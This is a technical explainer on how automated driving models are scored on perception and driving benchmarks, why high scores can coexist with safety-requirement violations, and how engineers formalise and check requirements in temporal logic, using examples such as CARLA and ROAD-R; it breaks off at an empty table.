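# Driving models that score well and still break safety requirements, and how to check them before release

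## How a driving system is built and how it is scored

An automated driving system is the set of sensors, computers and software that steers, accelerates and brakes a vehicle in place of a human driver. Much of the software now consists of learned models, which are neural networks trained on recorded or simulated driving instead of programmed with rules written by an engineer. Researchers compare these models on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of test cases with a formula that turns the results into a score. Safety engineers and lawmakers work with requirements, which are written conditions that a model's output or the vehicle's behaviour either meets or breaks in each case. Every case that breaks a requirement is a violation, whatever the average score, so a model can rank first on a benchmark and still break requirements.

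### From sensors to steering

The classical driving system is a chain of modules for sensing, localization, perception, prediction, planning and control (Nebot and Berrio Perez, *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, 2026). Vehicles usually carry several kinds of sensor because each has limitations. Cameras capture colour and fine detail, lidar measures distance with laser pulses to produce a three-dimensional point cloud, radar keeps working in rain, fog and darkness, and ultrasonic sensors cover the last metres when parking (Haeri Boroujeni, Mehrabi and colleagues, *All You Need for Object Detection*, 2025). Localization places the vehicle on a map. The perception model then uses the sensor data to determine which objects are in the road scene, what class they belong to, where they are and what they are doing. A prediction module forecasts where other road users will go over the next several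 seconds, the planner chooses the vehicle's path and speed, and a controller converts the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands.

Suppose a pedestrian steps out between two parked cars. The perception model should output a box around her labeled "pedestrian", the prediction module should predict that she will keep walking across the lane, and the planner should slow the car down. If the perception model misses her, the car will not brake for her even if the later modules work as designed. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) gives the example of a misclassified traffic light, a small perception error that leads to a wrong path and possibly a collision. Handovers between modules also lose information, since a detector typically passes on a box and a class label but drops the surrounding context. However, engineers can inspect what is passed on at each handover,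 so after a failure they can usually find the module that went wrong.

An end-to-end driving model merges the steps into one learned network that turns sensor data into a planned path, or directly into steering and acceleration. Training adjusts the whole network at once by passing the error in the final output back through every layer, so the network can form whatever internal description suits the driving task. Kapse traces the idea to ALVINN, a 1989 network that steered a vehicle from a coarse camera image and laser range finder data, using a single hidden layer of 29 units. Nebot and Berrio Perez put the commercial turning point in 2024, when Tesla replaced hand-written driving code with a single neural network in version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software, which a human driver must supervise.

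Most of these models first learn by imitation, which means matching what a human driver did in the same recorded situation. If the recorded driver rolled through a stop sign, this training pushes the model to do the same. Developers increasingly add a second stage, which *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls post-training. In this stage, developers refine the model using rewards, comparisons between better and worse trajectories, or corrections from a stronger model.

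*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that many influential end-to-end systems still produce a recognisable scene description as an intermediate step. UniAD, a 2023 model, still detects, tracks, maps and predicts, but its designers organised all of these tasks around the final plan. The paper also distinguishes models that report objects, lanes or free space while driving from models that learn to detect objects only as a training exercise and output just a path once in the car. For anyone checking requirements, this distinction matters more than whether a model is called end-to-end. Requirements on the reported scene can't be applied to a path-only model, and an engineer who wants to know why the car failed to stop has much less to go on.

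### Scoring perception

A detector outputs boxes, each with a class and a confidence score. To decide whether a box is right, evaluators measure its overlap with the true box, which a human annotator or a simulator supplies. They usually use intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. If a car occupies 2 by 4 metres seen from above, and the predicted box is the same size but one metre too far forward, the boxes share 6 square metres and together cover 10, so the IoU is 0.6. *EPSM* (Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues, 2025) gives 0.5 and 0.7 as the usual cut-offs for a correct detection, so this box would pass at 0.5 but fail at 0.7.

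Counting then yields two ratios:

- precision = correct detections / all reported detections
- recall = correct detections / all real objects

Precision and recall both depend on the confidence threshold, the value above which a box counts as a positive report. Lowering the threshold admits more boxes, so recall rises or stays level while precision usually falls. Average precision covers all thresholds by taking the area under the curve of precision against recall for one class of object. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of those areas over the classes, and f-mAP is mAP computed frame by frame on video. Averaging over thresholds makes it fairer to compare detectors, but the car has to run at a particular threshold, where two detectors with the same mAP can miss very different numbers of objects.

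None of these formulas includes an object's speed or its position relative to the car's path. In a hypothetical test set of 1,000 objects, 10 are pedestrians in the car's path. A detector that misses 20 objects has an overall recall of 980/1,000, or 98%. Overall recall is the same whether the 20 misses are all parked cars on the far side of the road or include all 10 pedestrians, but in the second case recall on the objects the car must brake for is zero.

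Requiring a higher overall recall does not solve this problem. Recall must exceed 99% to guarantee that the detector finds even one of the ten pedestrians in the path, and only 100% guarantees that it finds all ten. Averaging by class, as mAP does, does not solve it either. If the test set has 200 pedestrians, a detector that misses only those ten still has 95% recall on pedestrians.

If the 20 misses fell at random over the 1,000 objects, the chance of missing at least one of the ten pedestrians would be about 18%, which is already high for a requirement that covers every pedestrian. But misses cluster where objects are small, dark or half hidden, and where training examples are few. Haeri Boroujeni and colleagues note that driving datasets rarely capture near-collisions or pedestrians crossing in low light, which are the cases the requirement is about.

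Gamerdinger and colleagues constructed such a case from DeepAccident, a dataset of accident scenarios. A car approaches an intersection, and its perception system fails to detect the vehicle coming from the left that will hit it. Over the 28 frames they describe, the F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) stays between 0.76 and 0.93 because the system detects most of the other objects. Their own score, which weights each miss by its danger, drops from 0.74 to 0.04. They generated the misses with a statistical sensor model rather than a trained detector, so the example shows that F1 can stay high despite a dangerous miss, but not how often real detectors fail this way.

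### Scoring driving

Driving models are tested in two basic ways. In an open-loop test, the model proposes a path for each moment of a recorded human drive, and the evaluator measures how far that path lies from the one the human took. The model's proposals do not change what happens next in the recording. In a closed-loop test, the model drives, usually in simulation, and its decisions affect what happens next. A model that drifts ten centimetres to the left per second looks nearly perfect in an open-loop test, because it starts each step back in the middle of the lane, but it leaves the road in a closed-loop test.

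Some tests combine simulation with recordings, and *DriveE2E* (2025) sorts them by what controls the other road users and where the tested model's view comes from. Its own benchmark simulates the view but replays the other vehicles from recordings. The tested car's mistakes therefore play out in the simulation, but the other vehicles won't brake to avoid it.

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compiles figures for seven models that show how badly the open-loop distance can mislead. UniAD had the smallest distance from the human path, 0.73, but the second-lowest closed-loop score, 37.72. Hydra-NeXt had a larger distance, 0.92, and the best closed-loop score, 65.89. Across the seven models, the rank correlation between distance and closed-loop score was weak and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The paper also cites an earlier result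 by Li and colleagues, in which a small network that received only the car's own speed and acceleration, and no image of the road, matched the best open-loop results on nuScenes, a standard dataset.

Newer open-loop benchmarks score safety directly. NAVSIM takes a planned path of four seconds and computes

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 2·C + 5·EP) / 12

where NC stands for no at-fault collision, DAC for staying on the drivable area, TTC for time to collision, C for comfort and EP for progress. A collision sets the first factor to zero or cuts it, and so drags down the rest. Over eight models Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 between this score and closed-loop driving. That is much better than distance, though eight models are few, and the exceptions are instructive. SafeDrive had the best collision figures of all eight and came only fifth in closed loop. Wang and colleagues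 attribute this to excessive caution, which costs points for slowness. The closed-loop protocol they mostly used reports speed separately from the driving score, however, so the explanation is still a conjecture.

The driving score itself is a product. On the public leaderboard of CARLA, an open driving simulator, the score for one route is the percentage of the route completed times an infraction penalty P, and the overall score is the mean over all routes. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* define the penalty as

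P = 1 / (1 + Σ coefficient × number of infractions)

with coefficients of 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.70 for hitting a vehicle, 0.40 for running a red light and 0.25 for running a stop sign. A car that completes its route and hits one pedestrian on the way scores 50 for that route. If it completes nine other routes without fault, its mean is 95.

Until March 2025, CARLA multiplied the score by a fixed factor for each infraction. It changed this rule after entrants discovered that they could score higher by stopping early. To see why, suppose a car runs one red light in every fifth of its route, and each violation multiplies its score by 0.70, the value used in Bench2Drive, a benchmark of 220 short CARLA routes.

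| Share of route driven | Red lights run | Score by multiplication | Score under Leaderboard 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 14.0 | 14.3 |
| 40% | 2 | 19.6 | 22.2 |
| 60% | 3 | 20.6 | 27.3 |
| 80% | 4 | 19.2 | 30.8 |
| 100% | 5 | 16.8 | 33.3 |

In both columns, the car runs a red light every fifth of the route. Under the old rule, it scores highest if it stops after 60% of the route. Under the new rule, it scores highest if it finishes, and the same driving earns twice as many points, which is why CARLA advises against comparing scores across the two versions.

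Bench2Drive also reports a success rate, the share of routes that a model completes without an infraction. This is closer to a requirement than the driving score is, and models score lower on it. In the compilation by Wang and colleagues, SparseDriveV2 had a driving score of 89.15 and a success rate of 70%. The best model in the tables of Yang and colleagues, TakeVLA, had a driving score of 89.72 and a success rate of 73.73%, so more than a quarter of its routes still ended unfinished or with an infraction. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) notes that the success rate ignores how severe a failure was, so running a stop sign counts the same as hitting a pedestrian.

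### What a score leaves open

Benchmark scores can be used to rank models, but they may not show whether a model meets a requirement in a given case, particularly when "strong accuracy" means only "the best available on a hard benchmark". *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) reports that the best driving score on the earlier CARLA Leaderboard 2.0 was 6.8 out of 100. High scores also depend on the choice of cases. Yang and colleagues list many models near 90 on NAVSIM, where the leaders have become hard to tell apart. One of them, SpanVLA, scores 90.3 there but 40.1 on navhard, a split of more difficult scenes with a stricter procedure and additional traffic-rule terms.

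The requirements themselves differ in what they govern, and it is easy to take evidence about one sort for evidence about another.

A perception model may label one traffic light red and green at once, which is wrong whatever the light's true colour. Researchers can count such contradictions with ROAD-R, a set of road videos with written logical requirements.

**Timely detection of a hazard** means reporting it correctly and early enough for the car to respond. A detector that first reports a pedestrian eight metres ahead earns credit towards recall in every frame from then on, but a car at 50 km/h covers nearly 14 metres in a second and will not stop within eight.

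A **traffic rule** governs the vehicle's behaviour, often over a stretch of time. For example, a vehicle must stay stopped behind a school bus with flashing lights, a rule that driverless cars have broken on public roads. The planner can make the vehicle pull out even if the perception model correctly detects the bus and its lights throughout.

A scene description can be consistent and still omit a pedestrian. A car can also stop properly at a light that its perception model labeled both red and green, if the planner acts on the more cautious label. So a training method that removes contradictions from the scene description does not necessarily make the car notice pedestrians sooner or run fewer red lights. Each of those claims needs its own measurement, and the claim about red lights needs a test in which the model drives.

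## Writing a safety requirement that can be checked

A test program can't check an instruction as vague as "look out for pedestrians." Before the program can count violations, someone has to turn the instruction into a condition on data from a recording or simulator, such as positions, speeds, times, labels and confidence scores. Engineers start from either a hazard (a way the vehicle could hurt someone) or a legal text.

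### From a hazard to a limit on error

*Simulation Driven Design and Test for Safety of AI Based Autonomous Vehicles*, by Singh, Hari and colleagues, describes how to turn a hazard into a requirement that can be checked. Engineers first define the operational design domain, which is the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the system is meant to drive. They list the hazards there and turn each one into a safety goal. On a highway, for example, the car might cause a collision by suddenly changing speed, so the goal is to prevent unintended acceleration and braking. For each goal, they write driving scenarios that specify a stretch of road, the weather, and the other road users' starting positions and manoeuvres. The car is safe in a scenario if it never comes within a chosen distance of any other object.

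A program can check that condition, but it applies to the whole vehicle, and the team building the perception model needs a separate limit. Singh and colleagues consider deriving that limit from the vehicle's requirement hard because the planner adapts to whatever it receives and every perception component always makes small errors. They propose using simulations in which engineers add an error to the scene description at each time step, before it reaches the planner, and record whether the car stays safe. After many runs, the engineers can locate the boundary between tolerable and dangerous errors and use it to determine, for instance, how far ahead the model must place every object correctly.

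The search is large because a ten-second scenario with ten steps a second, five objects and four attributes per object has 2,000 separate errors to vary. Singh and colleagues therefore suggest concentrating on objects that could hit the car and using a fast simulator that skips the camera images. The resulting limits depend on the planner used in the simulation, so changing the planner means running the simulations again.

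A perception requirement also has to name the conditions in which it applies. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a detector that, when the car is 50 metres from a crossing, must identify pedestrians on or near it, in their correct position, under a listed set of camera conditions. The paper sorts these conditions into five groups. One group covers wear and tear in use, such as a displaced sensor, dirt or a scratched lens, and has 108 possible combinations. Combining all five groups would give more than 80 million, so someone must decide which to test.

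### Conditions on one frame

Propositional logic is enough for a condition on a single frame. It joins true-or-false statements with "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→). The traffic light requirement becomes

¬(Red ∧ Green)

*Machine Learning with Requirements* (Giunchiglia, Imrie and colleagues, 2023) lists 243 requirements for ROAD-R, including that a traffic light cannot be both red and green and that a traffic light cannot move. To check the first, a program compares each label's score with the confidence threshold. If a model gives red 0.7 and green 0.6, it breaks the requirement at a threshold of 0.5 but meets it at 0.65, so the requirement should state the threshold. A model that labels a red light only as green meets the requirement at either threshold.

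### The school bus rule

Staying stopped until a school bus turns off its flashing lights is a condition over time. Temporal logic adds operators for such conditions, chiefly □ ("always"), ◇ ("eventually") and U ("until"). Metric Temporal Logic attaches time limits to them, so ◇[0,2] means "at some point in the next two seconds". A first attempt at the rule is

□( (bus ahead ∧ signals active ∧ stopped) → (stopped W ¬signals active) )

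Whenever the car is stopped behind a bus with active signals, it must remain stopped until the signals go off. This "until" is the weak form, written W, which also allows recordings in which the signals never go off. With the ordinary "until", a car that waited correctly would fail if the recording ended before the signals went off.

Unfortunately, a car that drives past the bus at 50 km/h satisfies this formula. It never stops, so the condition before the arrow never applies. The engineer needs a second formula to make the car stop in the first place:

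□( (bus ahead ∧ signals active) → (bus ahead U[0,T] (stopped ∨ ¬signals active)) )

Within T seconds, the car must stop or the signals must go off, and the bus must stay ahead of the car until one of these happens.

Several words in these formulas still need definitions.

A requirement that a car be **stopped** needs a definition that can be checked. Measured speed fluctuates, so the definition can't rely on a speed of exactly zero. A threshold of 0.1 m/s alone would let a car creep six metres in a minute. A safer definition also limits how far the car can move after it first comes to rest, say to half a metre.

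The definition of "signals active" must account for flashing lamps, which are dark part of the time. If the program judges each frame separately, "¬signals active" becomes true in the first dark frame, and the car is allowed to drive off. For a lamp that flashes once a second, the engineer could count the signals as active if the lamp was lit at any time in the last 1.5 seconds. The engineer must also specify whether amber warning lights count.

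**Bus ahead.** This needs a distance, and it needs an answer from the local statute on whether the rule binds oncoming traffic.

The limit T also needs care. A car travelling at 50 km/h takes about 2.8 seconds and 23 metres to stop, assuming a reaction time of half a second and braking at 6 m/s². If the lights come on when the bus is ten metres ahead, the car cannot stop before reaching it, so the formula needs an exception.

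If the program gets the state of the lights from the car's own perception model, it will count a car that overlooks the lights as meeting the requirement. A test before release should therefore take the true state from the simulator or a human annotator. Engineers can then check separately whether the perception model reported the lights and whether the planner kept the car still.

### Logics made for perception output

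The school bus formulas use a fixed list of signals, but a perception model reports a different number of objects in every frame. Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues (2021), in *PerceMon*, explain how Timed Quality Temporal Logic (TQTL), which Dokhanchi and colleagues published in 2018, deals with this. A TQTL formula can range over all the objects in a frame and refer to each one's identity, class and confidence. It can also "freeze" a frame, which means storing its time or number for comparison with later frames. The project summary *Spatio Temporal Logics for Analyzing and Querying Perception Systems* has an example, given here in slightly tidied notation:

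□ x. ∀id@x. ( (C(x,id) = Cyclist ∧ P(x,id) > 0.7) → □ y. ( x ≤ y ≤ x+5 → (C(y,id) = Cyclist ∧ P(y,id) > 0.6) ) )

If the model labels an object as a cyclist with confidence above 0.7 in any frame, it must still label that object as a cyclist, with confidence above 0.6, in each of the next five frames. Five frames last half a second at 10 frames a second but only a fifth of a second at 25, so a new camera with a different frame rate would change the requirement unless the engineer rewrites it in seconds.

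The summary also offers a relaxed version that accepts a pedestrian detected within 40 pixels of where the cyclist was. Even if the car brakes for both, how much label-switching an engineer can allow depends on what the prediction module does with the label. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues, 2022) cites the fatal 2018 crash of an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona. Different sensors had detected the pedestrian, but the perception system did not settle on one class for her, so the car could not predict her path.

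TQTL has no way to express overlap or occlusion. Hekmatnejad and colleagues add these in Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic (STPL). One of their requirements, with simplified symbols, is

□ ∀a@x. ( (C(a) = Ped ∧ P(a) > 0.8) → □( τ−x ≤ 1 → ∃b.( b = a ∧ C(b) = Ped ∧ P(b) > 0.7 ∧ ∀c.( c ≠ b → box(b) ∩ box(c) = ∅ ) ) ) )

Here τ is the current time and x is the stored time, so τ−x ≤ 1 covers the second after x. Once the model detects a pedestrian with confidence above 0.8, it must keep detecting that pedestrian for one second with confidence above 0.7, and the pedestrian's box must not overlap any other box. The overlap condition is the spatial addition.

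Hekmatnejad and colleagues ran this formula on six frames from KITTI, a standard driving dataset, and the frames satisfied it. But no pedestrian in those frames had a confidence above 0.8, so the formula's condition never held. A report that a model met a requirement should also give the number of times the condition held. The formula would also fail on ordinary streets, where two people walking side by side have overlapping boxes even when the model detects both perfectly.

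PerceMon, a tool that checks such formulas frame by frame, comes with an example requirement that can penalize correct detections. It says that any object detected with confidence above 0.8, away from the edges of the image, must also have been present in the previous frame with confidence above 0.7. Balakrishnan and colleagues meant it to catch flickering detections. But if a pedestrian steps out from behind a van and the detector immediately reports her with confidence 0.9, the detection violates the requirement because she was absent from the previous frame. A developer could reduce such violations by making the detector slower to assign high confidence to new objects, but the car needs to detect pedestrians quickly.

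All these formulas share a larger gap. "For all objects" means all objects that the model reports, so missing a pedestrian entirely does not violate any of them. Hekmatnejad and colleagues state that, for most of their formulas, they assume the detector always detects objects. These checks are easy to run because they need no true labels, and they are good at finding contradictions. To catch a missed pedestrian, the program needs a record that the pedestrian was there, and the requirement must specify a distance by which the model must report the pedestrian.

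### How early the model must report a pedestrian

The distance depends on the car's speed v, its reaction time t and its braking rate b, which is assumed constant. The car travels v·t before the brakes act and v²/(2b) while braking. At 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), with a reaction time of 0.5 s and braking at 6 m/s², it stops in 6.9 + 16.1 = 23 metres.

Most systems do not brake for a single detection, because detectors produce false alarms. If the tracker, which links detections across frames, needs three frames at 10 Hz to confirm an object, and each frame takes a full tenth of a second, confirmation adds 0.3 s, or 4.2 metres. The general formula is

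first detection distance = v·(t + n/f) + v²/(2b) + margin

where n is the number of frames and f the frame rate. For this car the result is about 27 metres before any margin. The table gives the same sum for other speeds, and for a wet road on which the car is assumed to brake at only 4 m/s².

| Speed | Reaction and confirmation | Braking, dry | First detection, dry | Braking, wet | First detection, wet |
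|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 6.7 m | 5.8 m | 12 m | 8.7 m | 15 m |
| 50 km/h | 11.1 m | 16.1 m | 27 m | 24.1 m | 35 m |
| 70 km/h | 15.6 m | 31.5 m | 47 m | 47.3 m | 63 m |

Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so raising the speed from 50 to 70 km/h on a dry road adds 20 metres. Under the table's assumptions, the 50-metre detection distance from Shahbeigi and colleagues is enough at 70 km/h on a dry road, but only up to about 61 km/h on a wet one. A requirement for detection distance is therefore incomplete unless it states the speed and road surface.

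If the tracker needs three detections in a row and the model misses the object in the third frame, the count starts again and the car travels another 4.2 metres before it can react.

The requirement must also define "in the path" with a number. At 50 km/h on a dry road, the car takes about 3.1 seconds to stop after it first detects a pedestrian, and a pedestrian walking at 1.5 m/s covers nearly five metres in that time. The requirement must therefore include people who are still on the pavement but heading for the lane.

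Some pedestrians become visible too late for the car to stop. If one steps out from behind a van 15 metres ahead, no perception model can detect her at 27 metres. The perception requirement should therefore cover only visible pedestrians, and the planner needs a requirement for the rest. Where someone could emerge 15 metres ahead, the planner must limit the speed to about 34 km/h, the highest speed from which the same car can stop in time on a dry road.

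### What counts as a pedestrian

A sceptic will say that a logical requirement on a perception model only looks precise, because it depends on a word such as "pedestrian" that nobody has defined. Distance and speed have units, but no formula over pixel values separates images with a pedestrian from images without one. If such a formula existed, nobody would need to train a network.

The usual solution is to define a word such as "pedestrian" by labelled data. A pedestrian is then whatever the annotators marked as one under written instructions, and the requirement applies to those labels. This makes the test repeatable, but the result covers only the labelled cases, and the labels contain errors. Giunchiglia and colleagues mention that the training data for the ROAD-R models includes vehicles marked as both incoming and outgoing. Hekmatnejad and colleagues used an STPL formula to check KITTI's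 "largely occluded" labels and found inconsistencies in 17 of 21 sequences. An engineer who bases a requirement on labels should first check them for such errors.

Singh and colleagues describe another method, by Hu and colleagues, which uses human performance to set requirements for robustness to small image changes. A tester might blur or darken a photograph step by step until people no longer recognise the pedestrian, then require the model to recognise her at least up to that point. This avoids having to define a pedestrian in terms of pixels.

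Human sight is a reasonable benchmark for the model, but meeting it may not keep a pedestrian safe. On a dark road, people may recognise her at 20 metres, while a car travelling at 50 km/h must detect her from at least 27 metres away to stop in time. A camera model that matches human sight would meet the benchmark, but the car would still hit her. The engineer then has to lower the speed, add a sensor that works in the dark, or exclude such roads from the operational design domain. Human sight can therefore define what the model should recognise, but the required detection distance must be based on the car's stopping distance.

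### When two rules conflict

Rules that make sense separately can conflict on the road. For example, a car may have to cross a solid line to avoid an obstacle in its lane. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) replaces true-or-false rules with rules that score every possible outcome, where zero means full compliance. A speed limit rule can count the seconds spent above the limit, and a rule against harm can measure the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. A car that cannot fully comply with a rule can then be guided towards the outcome that violates it least.

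A rulebook ranks these rules by priority. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, there is a higher-ranked rule on which it does better. In an example by Censi and colleagues, a car is moving too fast to stop and must either hit an obstacle or cross a double solid line. The rule against collisions ranks higher, so the car crosses the line.

Censi and colleagues then add an oncoming vehicle in the other lane, so the car will collide with something whether it stays in its lane or changes lanes. They split the collision rule in two and give avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault priority over avoiding those that would not. The car therefore stays in its lane and hits the obstacle. This ordering limits the operator's liability, but may or may not limit injury. If the energy rule came first, the car might choose differently. Ideally, they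 would like national regulation to set such priorities after public discussion.

Benchmarks use weighted sums, so several minor violations can outweigh a serious one. Under the CARLA formula, running three red lights has a total coefficient of 1.2 and hitting a pedestrian has 1.0, so a car loses more points for the red lights. In a rulebook that ranks collisions above red lights, no number of red lights can outweigh hitting the pedestrian. However, this strict ranking can keep the car parked if the top rule measures the *probability* of a collision, because that probability is almost never exactly zero for a moving car. The engineer has to set a level below which the top rule counts as met, so that the lower rules can affect the car's choices.

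A rulebook can also leave two rules unranked, such as keeping to the lane and keeping clear of obstacles, so that developers can order them later. Censi and colleagues prove that developers can rank two unranked rules, merge rules of equal rank or add a new rule at the bottom without reversing any preference the rulebook has already fixed. This suits a common rulebook with regional additions, as long as the local rules can go at the bottom. The proof does not cover a new rule inserted higher up.

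A requirement can also include exceptions, instead of relying on a rulebook to rank conflicting rules. The survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) describes a framework in which the base rule forbids crossing a solid line, but an exception allows a car to cross with caution to pass a stalled vehicle. The car may behave the same way under either approach, but the violation count can differ, because a rulebook still treats the crossing as a violation, justified by a higher rule, while a program that applies the exception can record it as lawful. An assessor comparing two systems needs to know which convention each developer used.

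Human drivers settle such conflicts as they arise, sometimes accepting the risk of a fine. As *Mind the Gaps* (2025) points out, a driverless car has nobody on board to make that decision, so its developers have to set its general rules of behaviour when they build it.

### Translating traffic law

Lawmakers write for human readers, so much of the work in formalising traffic law is defining vague words. Maierhofer and colleagues, whose work Manas and colleagues summarise, translated interstate driving rules from German law and the Vienna Convention into temporal logic, including rules on following distance and overtaking. They later used Metric Temporal Logic to formalise rules on right of way and traffic lights at urban intersections. German law, for example, requires a "sufficient" distance to the vehicle ahead. To define this, they worked with legal experts and drew on court decisions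 and the German rule of thumb that the distance in metres should be half the speed in km/h.

A rule that sets the minimum following distance in metres at half the speed in km/h requires a 1.8-second gap at any speed, which is 50 metres at 100 km/h. A two-second rule requires 56 metres at 100 km/h. A car following at 52 metres at that speed complies with the first rule but breaks the second, so a violation rate for "unsafe following distance" means little without the definition used.

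Signal Temporal Logic measures how far a car is from breaking a rule, rather than only whether it breaks it. Under the 50-metre rule, the car at 52 metres has a margin of two metres. Thresholds can also be based on real-world practice. According to the survey, Yu and colleagues derived theirs from recordings of human drivers, and McLachlan and colleagues allowed 5% above the speed limit to match how police enforce it. Such thresholds let the car drive like the traffic around it, but they also let it break the law in ways that human drivers commonly do, and the developer may have to defend that in court.

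Manas and colleagues find that most work still handles only a subset of traffic rules, such as those for highway driving or basic traffic signals, and they call encoding the full traffic code of even one jurisdiction daunting. Unusual situations can also trigger several obscure rules at once, in a combination nobody has checked. Some researchers now have a language model look up and interpret the relevant law during the drive. In one system, a car approaching a school bus with flashing lights retrieves the statute, and the model recommends stopping. This extends coverage to any law in the database. However, a language model can generate a rule that does not exist or misinterpret an exception, and Manas and colleagues consider it safer for legal experts to write rules in restricted English that software translates into logic in a fixed way.

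Even a complete and correct translation of traffic law into checkable requirements could be too strict for ordinary traffic. At a four-way stop, human drivers edge forward to show they intend to go. A car that never does so may wait indefinitely, but edging forward too early can break the law.

Other requirements use terms that no sensor measures, such as "with caution" or the grip of a wet road, unless the car has some way to estimate it. Nearly every perception formula above also depends on recognizing "the same object", which is the job of a tracker that makes mistakes. In the KITTI frames used by Hekmatnejad and colleagues, the number 3 labels one pedestrian in the first frame and another in the second, so a program that compares object 3 across the two frames compares two different people.

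Engineers often discover such faults only after running a formula on real data, and Giunchiglia and colleagues expect them to revise requirements during development. But revising one requirement can affect another. Hekmatnejad and colleagues suggest that if requiring a constant class in every frame is too strict, the engineer could require the right class in at least four frames out of five. If a tracker needs three correct frames in a row, the model could then miss the third frame and the count would restart. The car at 50 km/h would need its first detection at about 31 metres instead of 27.

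## Counting contradictions in what a perception model reports

Once a requirement is written as a formula, a program can check everything a model reports against it and count the violations. *ROAD-R* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues, 2022) introduced the first public driving dataset with a list of logical requirements and tested six video models against them. More than 90% of the models' predictions broke at least one requirement. The published count does not separate contradictions, such as a light reported as both red and green, from violations caused by reporting too little.

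### What the requirements demand

The 22 videos, each about eight minutes long, come from *ROAD* (2021), a dataset built on the Oxford RobotCar recordings of street traffic. Annotators drew boxes around road users and traffic lights, frame by frame, and gave each box labels from a list of 41. Ten labels name the agent (pedestrian, car, bus and so on), 19 name an action and 12 a location. A typical box is labelled "pedestrian, moving towards the car, left pavement". Traffic light colours count as actions, and the list has separate labels for lights that govern the car's own lane and for other lights.

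ROAD-R adds 243 requirements on which labels may appear together on a box. Each applies to a single box in a single frame, so a missed pedestrian breaks none of them. By form, the published list divides as follows:

| Number | What the requirements demand | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 214 | Two labels never appear together | A traffic light is not both red and green |
| 19 | An action has a suitable agent | Whatever is crossing is a pedestrian or a cyclist |
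| 8 | A road user has at least one action | A pedestrian is moving, stopped, crossing or waiting to cross, for instance |
| 2 | Some label is present | Every box has an agent, and every agent except a traffic light has a location |

The list is strict, since only about five million of the roughly 2.2 trillion possible combinations of the 41 labels, or one in 440,000, meet all 243 requirements. It is also uneven. Of the 214 exclusions, 117 only prevent traffic-light labels from being combined with road-user labels, for example by ruling out an amber light that overtakes. But no requirement is that a traffic light must have a colour, so a model that boxed every light and never reported whether it was red would not violate any of them.

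Giunchiglia and colleagues wrote a first list of requirements by hand, removed those that followed from others, and then kept only those that every human-labelled box in the dataset satisfied. They left out rules of conduct, such as the rule that pedestrians should use crossings. People break those rules, and a model that correctly reported someone crossing elsewhere would have been marked wrong.

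The last filter removed some requirements that are plainly true. For example, it removed the rule that nothing can move towards the car and away from it at once, because annotators had mistakenly given some boxes both labels. The rule that a vehicle cannot be both incoming and outgoing, which the annotations also break, is missing too. The count therefore omits both contradictions when a model makes them. Giunchiglia and colleagues wanted the requirements to agree with the data and the dataset to stay compatible with earlier work. That makes sense for training but less sense for measurement, because a tester can keep the true rules and correct or exclude the faulty boxes.

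The filter can also let through a rule that holds for the annotations but not for the street. One requirement is that a light cannot be both red and amber, but British traffic lights, including Oxford's, show red and amber together just before green. Every human-labelled box passed, so the annotators presumably chose one colour for that phase. A model that correctly reported both lamps would violate the requirement. Another requirement is that a cyclist cannot brake, apparently because the dataset's definition of "brake" mentions a vehicle's brake lights.

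### Six models, three measures

All six models are versions of 3D-RetinaNet, a detector that takes a short run of video frames and outputs boxes with a score for each label. They differ in how they combine information over time:

- C2D pools image features across frames.
- I3D extends an image network's filters into the time dimension.
- RCN, RCLSTM and RCGRU are recurrent, which means that they carry information forward from one frame to the next.
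- SlowFast runs one pathway at a low frame rate for the content of the scene and another at a high rate for motion.

Giunchiglia and colleagues trained all six on eight-frame sequences for 30 passes through the training data, with the same settings except for a lower learning rate for SlowFast. The detector compares each label's score with the confidence threshold separately, so it can report red and green together.

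They then computed three measures at nine thresholds, from 0.1 to 0.9, counting the full set of labels on one box as one prediction. The measures were the share of predictions that broke at least one requirement, the average number of requirements broken per prediction, and the share of the 243 requirements that were broken at least once.

The share of faulty predictions was lowest, at more than 90%, with a threshold of 0.1, and reached 99% with a threshold of 0.9. (*Machine Learning with Requirements*, by Giunchiglia and colleagues, cites the same results but gives the minimum as 89%.) Most predictions broke about two requirements. All six models labelled some lights red and green at once. I3D, for example, labelled a light red and, one frame later, both red and green.

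RCGRU was more accurate than C2D, with an f-mAP of 30.78 against 27.57, but it violated requirements more often, so f-mAP cannot stand in for a violation count. The six models' scores are within about three points of each other, which is too close to show much about how f-mAP and violations relate in general.

*Machine Learning with Requirements* gives a clearer example of the same point, from medicine. Giunchiglia and colleagues trained models to predict a patient's risk of diabetes within one year, two years and so on up to ten. The predicted risk must never fall as the period grows. Random forests were the least accurate at five years but had the fewest violations, which affected about 20% of patients. Neural networks broke the requirement for over 99% of patients. These models always output a number, so none of the violations can be an omission.

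The driving models were far from accurate. RCGRU's 30.78 was the top score of the six at an overlap of 0.5, and at an overlap of 0.75 the best was RCLSTM with 16.64. The averages also conceal large differences between labels. Packo (2024), in *Combining Deep Learning and Logical Constraints on ROAD-R*, a master's thesis at UCLouvain in Belgium, retrained RCGRU and reports the average precision of several labels for one of the resulting models:

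| Label | Average precision |
|---|---|
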